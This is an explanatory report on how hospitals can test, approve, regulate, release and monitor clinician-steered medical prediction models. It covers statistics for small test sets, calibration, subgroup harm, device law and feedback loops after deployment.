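Accuracy rises from 79.9% (123 of 154 women) to 84.4% (130 women). Only the 15 women on whom the models differ help show which model is better. The changed model is right for 11 of them and the original for 4. If the models were equally good, each would have the same chance of being the correct one for any of these women, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time. The 4.5-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the change made the model better.

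By the same reasoning, when two equally good models differ on 15 of 154 patients, luck alone gives the difference in accuracy a standard deviation of √15 / 154, or 2.5 percentage points. If the hospital tested each model on a different group of 154 patients, the standard deviation would be about 4.6 points.

### Gains that come from repeated attempts

Suppose a nurse tries ten changes. None of them makes the model better or worse on the whole, but each one changes whether the model is right for 15 of the 154 women. The apparent gains then vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the attempts are independent and the gains roughly follow a normal distribution, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero:

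1.54 × 2.5 points = about 3.9 points

Her best version would seem to get six more women right, even though none of her changes had improved the model. In practice, attempts resemble each other and share the same starting model, so chance produces a smaller apparent gain. If the gains have a correlation of 0.5, the best version's expected gain from chance alone falls to about 2.7 points.

A useless change is even more likely to show at least some improvement. If the old and new models differ on 15 patients, a tie is impossible, so it has a 50% chance of appearing to help. The chance that at least one of three independent useless changes appears to help is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

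*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for how large a test set must be to rule this out. Suppose a team wants a 95% chance that its accuracy figures for ten models are all within 5 percentage points of the truth. If it fixes all ten models in advance, it needs about 1,200 patients. If it designs each model after seeing the last score and tests it on new patients, it needs about 12,000 in total. These formulas assume the worst case, so most projects would need fewer patients.

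Some evidence suggests that the danger of reusing a test set is smaller in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* describes how researchers built new test sets for well-known image collections that developers had used for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old ones still did better, and the researchers found little or no overfitting. However, the original test sets contained at least 10,000 images each. If two equally good models differ on 10% of 10,000 images, the standard deviation of the difference in their scores is only 0.3 percentage points, and the best of ten useless changes would gain about half a point by chance. Chance gains would be much larger for a clinical team with 154 patients.

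### What this means for the steering studies

In the 2025 comparison, 84% of the manual group and 67% of the automated group raised the model's accuracy. If every participant had made three useless attempts, each with an even chance of raising measured accuracy, 87.5% could have succeeded at least once by luck. These percentages, and the 88.8% in the EXMOS hybrid group, are therefore poor evidence that individual participants made the model better for new patients.

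The share of successful attempts is a little more informative. It was 0.51 in the automated group, about what useless changes would achieve. The manual group's 0.71 is harder to put down to luck, although one lucky change may count as several successes if someone keeps it and adds to it. Useless changes may also have succeeded less than half the time. The EXMOS team chose its algorithm partly by test accuracy, so the starting score may have been slightly lucky and harder to beat.

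Luck alone doesn't explain why the manual group did better than the automated one. Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of attempts, so both groups had similar opportunities to get lucky. Luck could still have favoured the manual group if its changes affected more patients. For instance, if each manual attempt changed the result for 30 patients instead of 15, the best of ten useless attempts would gain about 5.5 points instead of 3.9. But nobody has shown that this happened. The study is still good evidence that manual control led to higher scores on these test patients. We don't know whether the gains would carry over to other patients.

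### How many patients the comparison needs

A data scientist can estimate the size of the test from three things: how large a gain matters, how many patients the change will affect, and how sure the team wants to be. A common choice is an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 below stand for these two choices:

patients = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of patients whose result changes / gain²

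Here a result changes if one model is right about the patient and the other is wrong. For a gain of 2 points, with changed results for 10% of patients, this gives:

2.8² × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 patients

In a test of this size, the new model would correct about 118 of the old model's errors and make 78 new ones. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 314 patients, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 7,840. With only 154 patients, the team could reliably detect a gain only if it were at least about 7 points, and few corrections to a reasonable dataset will improve the model that much.

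The formula also works for language models, where the errors that matter are often rare. Suppose 2% of discharge summaries contain a wrong dose and a new prompt would halve that rate. If the two prompts make their mistakes on different patients, their results differ for 3% of patients and the gain is 1 percentage point, so the team needs about 2,350 patients. Few hospitals can have clinicians check that many pairs of summaries. Hospitals could instead use software to compare the doses with the medication list and have clinicians read only the mismatches and a sample of the rest.

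### Whether the predicted risks are right

Calibration is the agreement between the risks a model predicts and how often the disease occurs. If the model predicts a 30% risk for each of 100 women, about 30 of them should have diabetes. A change to the data can worsen calibration without affecting AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. For example, balancing the classes with synthetic patients can raise a predicted risk from 30% to 44%.

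Checking that a model's average predicted risk is correct is not enough, because its predictions can still be wrong for groups of patients. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for 200 women and 50% for another 200, which amounts to 20 and 100 expected cases. The actual total is also 120, but 40 cases are in the first group and 80 in the second. The first group's actual risk is therefore 20%, twice the predicted risk. If the clinic offers a blood test only to women with a predicted risk of at least 15%, it will miss all 40 cases in that group.

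*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* describes four levels of calibration. At the lowest, the average predicted risk matches the overall disease rate. For decisions about patients, a model should reach the third level, where the disease rate among patients with the same predicted risk matches that risk. A calibration plot shows whether it does by plotting predicted risks against observed rates.

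Statisticians also report the calibration slope, which should be 1. In the example it is about 0.45, because the model's low risk estimates are too low and its high ones too high. Overfitting typically pushes the slope below 1, so a team that has tried many versions of the data should check it especially carefully.

Many researchers skip this check. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* found that only 31 of 69 studies reported any measure of calibration.

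One reason may be that calibration takes a lot of patients to measure. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each test had 100 patients. Among those with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated rate of deterioration ranged from about 0 to 30%, depending on the test. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. They then calculated how many patients a proper test of the model would need:

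| Measure | Width of the 95% confidence interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cases / expected cases | 0.22 | 423 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 |
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 |
| Net benefit (standardized) at a 30% risk threshold | 0.2 | 407 |

The test should therefore have at least 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. If 5% of the records are likely to be incomplete, the hospital should plan for 999. These numbers depend on how common the outcome is and how widely the predicted risks vary, so other hospitals should calculate their own, which a data scientist can do with one line of code in the team's software, pmvalsampsize. The older rule of thumb, at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, would have given only 233 patients here.

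A sample of 949 is enough to describe how one model performs, and 1,960 is enough to show that one model is slightly more accurate than another.

### An overall gain that harms older women

Suppose a clinic tests two models on 1,000 women, of whom 200 are 50 or older. An expert has set limits on several variables to remove extreme values from the training data, but the limits also removed many older women with diabetes.

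| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all women | 76.8% | 80.2% |
| Specificity, all women | 78.3% (564 of 720) | 82.8% (596 of 720) |
| Sensitivity, all women | 72.9% (204 of 280) | 73.6% (206 of 280) |
| Sensitivity, under 50 | 70% (140 of 200) | 79% (158 of 200) |
| Sensitivity, 50 and over | 80% (64 of 80) | 60% (48 of 80) |

All three overall figures improve, but the new model misses 16 more older women with diabetes than the old one. Overall net benefit can also rise despite these misses. With w at 1/4, it increases from 0.165 to 0.175 for all women but falls from 0.275 to 0.210 for older women, even though their false alarms drop from 36 to 24.

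A small test would not reveal the problem. Among 154 women with the same mix of ages, about 12 would be older women with diabetes, and the number the model found would fall from ten to seven, which could easily be chance. The team needs about 60 older women with diabetes to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points, and about 250 to measure it to within 5.

The more groups a team checks, the more likely it is to find a difference that isn't real. If it tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is 64%. The team should therefore choose a few groups in advance, starting with those that lost records in the edit, and decide how large a fall in sensitivity it would accept. A surprising result in any other group is a reason to collect data on more of those patients before release.

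### Negative controls

A negative control is a test that should find nothing, so if it finds something, the testing procedure is faulty. The accession-number experiment in Bern was a negative control, and a data scientist can routinely run similar checks.

The first check works like the coin-toss check for code-free platforms. The data scientist shuffles the labels among the patients, then repeats the splitting, training and testing. AUC should be about 0.5. Accuracy is a poor guide here if one label is more common than the other. With 154 test patients, a single run can produce an AUC between about 0.4 and 0.6 by luck, so a reliable average takes perhaps 20 runs. If the average is clearly above 0.5, the same patients are probably in both the training and test sets. The check will not expose a variable that gives away the diagnosis, because shuffling also breaks the link between that variable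 and the label.

Comparing the expert's edits with random ones tests whether her choices mattered. Suppose she removes 40 training records and accuracy on the practice set rises by 2 points. The data scientist removes 40 random training records, retrains the model, and does this 200 times. If 50 of the random removals raise accuracy by at least as much, her selection was not clearly better than chance. If she picked the best of ten attempts, each of the 200 trials should also use the best of ten random removals. The steering studies could have used this control to show how much of the participants' success came from luck.

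As with label corrections, the simplest control is to retrain the old model on the old data several times and see whether the gain is larger than the variation between runs.

### Later patients and another hospital

Even a locked test set usually comes from the same hospital and years as the training data. The next step is to run both models on patients who arrived after the training data ended, to see whether the gain persists when patients, treatment and record-keeping change. A clinic that sees 25 suitable patients a week will have 949 after about 38 weeks and 1,960 after about a year and a half. Recent records are quicker to get and serve the same purpose, as long as nobody used them to build or edit either model.

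Evaluating the model at another hospital shows whether it has learned local habits, such as which patients get a test and how staff record it. The team should run the old model there too. If both models do badly, the edit may not be the cause, and the cut-off may only need adjusting for that hospital. If only the new model does badly, the expert has probably fitted the data too closely to her own hospital. If the model will be used only at the expert's hospital, evaluating it on later patients there matters more.

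Outside tests are often too small. Riley and colleagues describe a model for predicting back pain intensity that its developers tested on 53 people. The model explained 40% of the variation in pain, but the true figure could have been from 20% to 60%. A precise test would have needed 886 people.

A good test result can also become outdated. The developers of the covid-19 model trained it on 66,705 patients and tested it on 8,239 others in London, where its calibration slope was 0.96. Riley and colleagues still call for a new test, because vaccines and new treatments have since changed how patients fare.

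### Reporting the result

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the current guidance for reporting clinical prediction models. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for orthopaedics, recommends that researchers report every measure they chose in advance, with confidence intervals, on the training data and each test set. Moons and colleagues provide 18 questions for judging whether an evaluation is biased.

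When clinicians have steered a model, the report should also state how many versions they tried, which scores they saw along the way and how often anyone used the locked test set. A gain of 4 points on 154 patients is weaker evidence of improvement after ten attempts than after one.

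## Deciding who may approve a change, and what the law requires

Before a hospital uses a changed model, even one that tested well, someone has to judge whether the clinical reasoning is sound, and someone has to accept the remaining risk. For many products, the hospital can't make the change itself because the vendor controls the training data. Where it can, making the change may give the hospital the legal duties of a manufacturer.

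### An approval process

Bhattacharya and colleagues want peers to approve changes, but they haven't tested a procedure for this. The procedure suggested below gives each judgment to someone able to make it.

1. A clinician proposes the change in writing. She describes the fault, the evidence for it, the exact records or variables she wants to change, and which patients might be worse off.
2. Two colleagues review the clinical reasoning separately. At least one comes from a department that will use the model. They give their verdicts before they hear any test results, because a rise in accuracy can make a weak reason look convincing.
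3. A data scientist makes the change in a copy of the data, tests the new model and reports how many versions the team tried.
4. A named person with the power to refuse, such as the medical director, accepts the remaining risk or sends the proposal back. This person should not have proposed the change.

In the invented clinic from the last section, an expert's limits removed many older women with diabetes from the training data. If her proposal had said only "remove extreme values", her colleagues would have had little reason to object. The form should therefore show how many patients would be removed, by age, sex and diagnosis. Software can produce these counts.

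The data scientist would then have found that the new model detected diabetes in 18 more of the younger women but missed it in 16 more of the older women. Statistics can't show whether that trade-off is acceptable. The named person would have to decide, and would probably ask for a version that didn't harm the older women.

### Who does what at each level of control

Requiring four people to approve every click would bring the work to a halt, so the checks below increase with the level of control.

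| Level | Who decides | Who else checks | What the clinician needs to know | Protected time for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flag or override one output | The treating clinician | Nobody beforehand | What the output means, and whether the software trains on overrides | An hour of introduction |
| 2. Supply or correct labels | A panel with an adjudicator | A data scientist | The exact definition of the label | About two minutes per case, plus time for disputes |
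| 3. Approve proposed corrections | The clinician and one colleague | A data scientist | How to tell an impossible value from a rare one | Half an hour each per correction |
| 4. Change records and variables | The named person, after two peer reviews | A data scientist | Where the data came from, why values are missing, and whom the model will serve | Two to four hours a week during the project |
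| 5. Build and retrain a model | The named person, after two peer reviews | A data scientist who reads the code, and a specialist in device law | All of the above, plus leakage and test sets | A day a week, often for months |

The times are rough planning estimates, because no study seems to have measured how long such a process takes. A level 3 correction that alters hundreds of records should go through the level 4 process.

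### Training and time

Most participants in the steering studies raised the model's accuracy within half an hour, so people need only a short introduction to operate the controls. But the studies didn't test whether participants could tell a real improvement from one due to chance. They also didn't compare people who had taken a course with people who hadn't, so we don't know how much training would help.

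A hospital could test its reviewers with ten proposals based on old data, including three that would harm a group of patients. A data scientist would prepare the proposals and ask each reviewer which ones to approve. A reviewer who approves all ten needs more practice, whatever courses she has taken. The test would also show which kinds of harm reviewers can't detect from the form.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, requires organizations that provide or use AI systems to support their staff's AI literacy, but it does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Complying with it therefore doesn't show that a clinician is ready to approve a change.

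Time may be harder to find than training. Most of the clinicians who agreed to label the intensive-care notes, for example, quit before they had finished. Suppose a hospital considers 40 changes a year, and each takes the proposer two hours and the two reviewers half an hour each:

40 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 120 hours a year

That is about two and a half hours a week, not counting any labelling. If the hospital can't free up this time, it should make fewer changes rather than drop the reviews. Clinicians who do this work in their lunch break will tend to approve whatever they are shown.

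### One clinician or a group

A specialist may know more about her patients than anyone who reviews her proposals. Group approval also takes time, and a known fault stays uncorrected until the committee meets. These are good reasons to let her decide alone if, like the radiotherapist in the earlier example, she checks every result herself.

The case for group approval is stronger when other people have to act on the model's output. If one expert decided alone, that expert's rating habits would apply to the whole hospital, and these habits differed widely among the Glasgow consultants. Colleagues can also catch mistakes and, in rare cases, deliberate manipulation.

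How many harmful changes two reviewers catch depends on how independent their judgments are. If each notices a harmful change 60% of the time, independently of the other, at least one will notice it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of good changes and either can block a proposal, together they will block 19% of them. Two colleagues who trained in the same department probably miss some of the same problems, so the second would add less protection than this.

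Under majority voting, seven doctors who treat adults could outvote one paediatrician and approve a change that makes the model worse for children. The department whose patients face the greatest risk should therefore be able to veto a change. Stopping a dangerous model should need less agreement than changing it (see "Releasing, monitoring and undoing a change").

### What a vendor leaves to the hospital

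Most clinicians use products whose training data they cannot see or change. They can reject an answer and report a fault, and the hospital can sometimes choose the cut-off for an alert. Some vendors now let hospitals retrain a model on their own patients' data.

The best-studied example is a model from Epic Systems, a US maker of patient record software. It warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version came with fixed settings, and its results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools did worse in outside tests than the company had reported.

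In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can retrain on their own past patients' records. Epic still supplies the algorithm, and the label is fixed in advance. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model learns to predict sepsis under the international Sepsis-3 definition.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare the sites, the researchers chose a cut-off for each that detected 60% of sepsis cases before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

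| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that detects 60% of cases (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Among 1,000 Michigan patients, about 41 would develop sepsis. The model would flag about 188 patients, of whom only 25 would develop sepsis. The researchers suggest silencing repeat alerts for the same patient and having nurses screen flagged patients.

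The last row of the table makes the results look even worse. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before one was available. If we count these patients as missed cases in Michigan's figures, the model detected only about 42% of all sepsis cases in time (60% of the remaining 69.9%).

A hospital can change how many cases a model detects without changing the data, by choosing a different cut-off. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to detect 60% of the cases in the test, while Emory needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's cut-off. Clinicians should help choose the cut-off, because they know how many false alarms the wards can handle.

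The first version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, and the second did better at each one. But the second version also uses a different type of algorithm, and nobody tested it without local retraining. The study therefore can't show how much the retraining helped, let alone whether clinicians could have improved the results by correcting the records first. It also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

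Retraining can also teach a model a hospital's mistakes. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If a hospital's training labels follow the same rule, patients whose sepsis the doctors overlooked will be labeled as not having it. Clinicians could look for these missed cases by reading the charts of patients who deteriorated without receiving antibiotics.

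A hospital has the most influence before signing the contract. It should ask to inspect the local records before retraining and to see how the original and retrained versions perform on the same patients. As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations still had the first. Hospitals that negotiate together may get terms that one hospital could not.

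### US law

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. Congress made an exception for some software that advises health professionals. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated January 29, the FDA explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
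- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a single blood test result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

In one of its examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA also classes sepsis alerts as devices, because they give a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision.

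The guidance is not binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that critics accused the FDA of adding conditions to the 2022 version that Congress had not written into the law.

Once software counts as a medical device, a significant change to it may need a new FDA review. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA assesses together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

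Such a plan could cover retraining on local data. But the manufacturer submits it as part of its application, so a hospital can't write one for a product it has licensed. Clinicians can ask the vendor whether its plan allows local retraining and what tests it requires afterwards.

### EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, has an exemption for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. Article 5(5) frees the hospital from most of the regulation, but the device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements. The main conditions are:

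- The hospital doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under a suitable quality management system.
- It explains in its records why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs well enough.
- It documents the design, purpose and performance, and publishes a declaration about the device.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

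The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices that contain AI and that an outside body must assess before sale. Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a hospital becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

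A modification is substantial if it changes the purpose the system was assessed for, or if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Nobody can yet say exactly which kinds of retraining this covers. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on this.

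These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment moved their start date to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients. Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A hospital that retrains an old model in 2029 might therefore bring it under the Act.

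When a hospital becomes the provider, the original provider must give it technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

The rules may change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and change the AI Act's list of product laws. A hospital should check the current text before it starts a project.

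### The UK position

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software with a medical purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has generally treated a device that a hospital makes for its own patients as not placed on the market, which leaves it outside most of these rules. This does not apply if the hospital supplies the device to another legal entity, such as another NHS trust.

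NHS organizations in England also have to follow a safety standard called DCB0160 when they introduce or change health software. It requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management, to oversee the assessment of possible harm. This role is close to that of the named person in the approval process above, although the officer still needs a data scientist to test the model.

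Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* sets out the Commission's proposed changes to those rules.

### Three cases

**Editing a prompt.** A ward doctor changes the prompt for discharge summaries so that they list pending tests first. This doesn't give the software a new purpose, so the software's legal status is unlikely to change in any of these places. A colleague's review and a test on past cases should be enough to approve it.

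Suppose she also adds, "Warn the reader if this patient may be developing sepsis." In the US, the software would perform a function that the FDA lists as a device. In the EU, the new purpose could make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without any right to the model developer's documentation. British device law also depends on the intended purpose. Reviewers should therefore check whether a prompt edit gives the model a new purpose, even if the edit is only one sentence long.

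**Retraining a licensed model.** In the US, a hospital that wants to retrain a vendor's sepsis model on three years of its own records should first get written confirmation that the manufacturer's FDA authorization covers the retraining. If it doesn't, the manufacturer should resolve the matter with the FDA before anyone retrains the model.

In the EU, the hospital should ask now who is responsible rather than wait until 2028, because the Medical Device Regulation already gives the manufacturer's duties to anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance. The hospital is much better placed if the manufacturer designed the product for local retraining and had this assessed. In England, the hospital has to update its safety assessment under DCB0160.

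**Using a home-made classifier.** An eye specialist builds a model that detects papilledema from photographs, as the Leicester team did, and wants to use it in her clinic. In the US, the model is a medical device because it analyses medical images, even if it explains its answers clearly. US rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, but it is less clear whether this exemption covers a model that a whole hospital uses. A diabetes model that uses only age, BMI and a single glucose result is more likely to fall outside the device rules, provided doctors can review the basis for its predictions.

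In the EU, the specialist's hospital could rely on the exemption in Article 5(5). The hardest condition may be showing that no product on the market would do the job well enough, and a lower price would not satisfy it. The AI Act's high-risk duties may not apply, because devices under this exemption don't need an outside assessment, but a model for emergency triage could still be high-risk under Annex III. In Great Britain, she could probably use the model within her own trust, but she couldn't simply pass it on to a colleague elsewhere.

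### Who answers for harm

Suppose the clinic with the faulty limits had released its new model, and an older woman had gone blind because the model missed her diabetes. The clinician who set the limits has no training in machine learning. No reported court case seems to have settled who would be liable, and the answer will vary by country.

The patient would probably claim against the hospital first. Employers are generally liable for the negligence of their employees, and the hospital also chose to release the model. The court might ask whether the hospital had tested the model on older women and whether anyone with the right skills had reviewed the change. A hospital would find it hard to defend letting one clinician retrain a model alone.

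The clinician could still face a claim or a complaint to her professional body. She could reasonably be expected to know that a limit on glucose would remove diabetic patients, and to admit when a task was beyond her, but not to foresee a statistical side effect that only a data scientist could have found. The doctor who treated the patient might also have to explain why he relied on the model's answer.

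A vendor will probably argue that the hospital's change caused the harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, may strengthen this argument. If someone substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service, the directive treats them as the manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. It is still uncertain how courts will apply the directive to a hospital that retrains a model only for its own patients.

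Signatures on an approval form can show who judged what, but they can't resolve these questions. The clinician should sign for the clinical reason, the data scientist for the test, and the named person for the decision to release the model. If they all sign for everything, each may assume someone else has checked the difficult part. Before the work starts, the hospital should also write the role into the clinician's job description and confirm that her insurance covers it, since a policy for treating patients may not cover changes to software.

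## Releasing, monitoring and undoing a change

A changed model that has passed its tests and been approved can still fail on the wards. Live records may reach it in a different format, or staff may respond to its alerts in unexpected ways. A hospital should therefore release the new version in stages and be ready to roll back to an earlier version of the data and the model. But a rollback doesn't undo what clinicians did and wrote down while the model was in use, and those records may end up in the next version's training data.

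### A release procedure

Suppose a hospital uses a model that warns staff when a ward patient is likely to die or need intensive care. Clinicians have corrected its training data, and the retrained version is ready. The following steps come from ordinary software practice and the studies described below, but no hospital study seems to have tested them as a whole.

1. Save the old version with everything it needs to run, and practise restoring it.
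2. Run the new version silently beside the old one for several weeks. Both score every patient, but staff see only the old version's alerts.
3. Write down the limits at which the hospital will stop the release.
4. Switch on the new version in one or two wards, where a clinician reviews its alerts every day.
5. Extend it ward by ward, and reduce the review only while the results stay within the limits.

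The silent run shows how many alerts the wards would get and whether the live data arrive correctly. Clinicians should also read the records of patients on whom the two versions disagree. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, an update meant to improve a model can introduce new errors that an overall score will not reveal. Skipping this step can leave a poor model in use. Hundreds of US hospitals had deployed the first Epic sepsis model, yet an outside test described in *From Algorithm to Bedside* found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

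A silent run can't show how staff will react to the alerts, so the next step is a small release. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Utah's October 2026 acne-prescribing pilot. Physicians approve every AI prescription for the first 100 patients. They then review prescriptions daily after the fact for a stage of 500, and after that they check a weekly sample.

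The hospital should release the change to wards in random order, so that the wards still waiting provide a fair comparison. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that most studies of deployed models only compare results before and after the release, so other changes at the hospital may explain any difference.

Stopping limits should be numerical. In another Utah pilot, an AI from the company Legion handles prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows the pilot to move to monthly samples only if physicians agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first limit allows four disagreements, so an AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still have a 13% chance of passing. The second allows nine, and the same AI would almost certainly fail it.

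Physicians also disagree with each other, as the labelling studies found. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore asks companies to report both how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with one another.

### Keeping versions together

A saved model file is not enough for a rollback. The hospital should store these items under one version number:

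- the training data, with the author, date and reason for every edit
- the code and the trained model
- the cut-off and all other settings
- the test results, and the scores for a fixed set of past patients

When a hospital restores an earlier model, it is easy to forget to restore the alert cut-off too. If a hospital restored a model like Michigan's sepsis model but left Emory's much higher cut-off in place, most of the model's alerts would disappear.

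For a language model, the version should also include the prompt, the document collection and the exact model the vendor was running. If the vendor has withdrawn that model, restoring the old prompt may not restore the old behaviour. Before signing the contract, the hospital should ask how long old models will remain available.

To rehearse a rollback, the team restores the old version on a test system, runs the fixed set of past patients and checks that every score matches the saved one. Someone should time the rehearsal and try it once at night, when the data scientist is at home. The wards also need a way to work without any model, because some faults affect both versions. For example, if the laboratory starts reporting glucose in mmol/l instead of mg/dl, a value of 130 becomes 7.2, and both versions will treat it as 7.2 mg/dl.

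### How a working model spoils its next training set

Suppose the model flags 120 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff respond to the alerts, and treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of these 60. Another 20 patients, whom the model did not flag, also deteriorate.

| | Without extra treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 120 (50%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
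| Deteriorations that the model flagged | 60 of 80 (75%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will predict a risk of 25% for such patients, which is lower only because staff treated them. If the wards respond to predicted risks of 40% or more, the next 120 patients like these will get no alert and no extra treatment, and 60 will deteriorate instead of 30. Mixing in older data may not prevent this. If half of the similar patients in the training data came from before the model's release, the predicted risk would be 37.5%, still below the cut-off.

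Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* for any risk score that replaces one clinicians already act on. It can also affect a hospital's first AI model, because nurses have long used simpler warning scores. In *The early warning paradox*, Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that ignoring these scores can produce paradoxical results when researchers evaluate a new model.

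The silent run has the same weakness. Staff treat the patients the old version flags, so some of its correct warnings look like false alarms. A new version that doesn't flag those patients will appear more accurate.

### When a model's mistakes come back as labels

A model's errors can also enter the records as facts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The model flags 80 of them, along with 90 patients who don't have it. Doctors find the 20 missed cases themselves and reject 60 of the wrong flags, but they accept the other 30 and record pneumonia for those 30 patients.

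The records now show 130 cases, 30 of them false. Measured against these records, the model's precision appears to be 65% (110 of 170 flagged patients) instead of 47% (80 of 170), and its sensitivity appears to be 85% instead of 80%. A version retrained on these labels will suggest pneumonia more readily for patients like those 30, and doctors may accept some of those suggestions too.

Sometimes a label is accurate, but the model helped cause the outcome it records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors who withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicted that the patient would die. If she then dies, the prediction looks correct, and no review of her chart can show whether she would have survived with continued treatment.

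Higher accuracy doesn't rule out this kind of damage. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an experiment with everyday images in which models labelled part of their own future training data. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. Accuracy rose by 2.4% when models supplied half of the new labels and by 1.6% when they supplied 80%, but the models' bias towards one label also grew, and it grew faster at 80%.

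### From simulations to a real hospital

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this cycle with data from about 31,000 intensive-care stays. When the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation could record the patient as having died, as if doctors had switched to palliative care. As the model was repeatedly updated on the altered records, it raised false alarms for a larger share of survivors, but its AUC stayed stable because it still ranked patients in much the same order.

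A model that was never updated did worse than one updated with correct labels, but better than one updated with the altered labels. False alarms grew more slowly when the simulated doctors trusted the model less.

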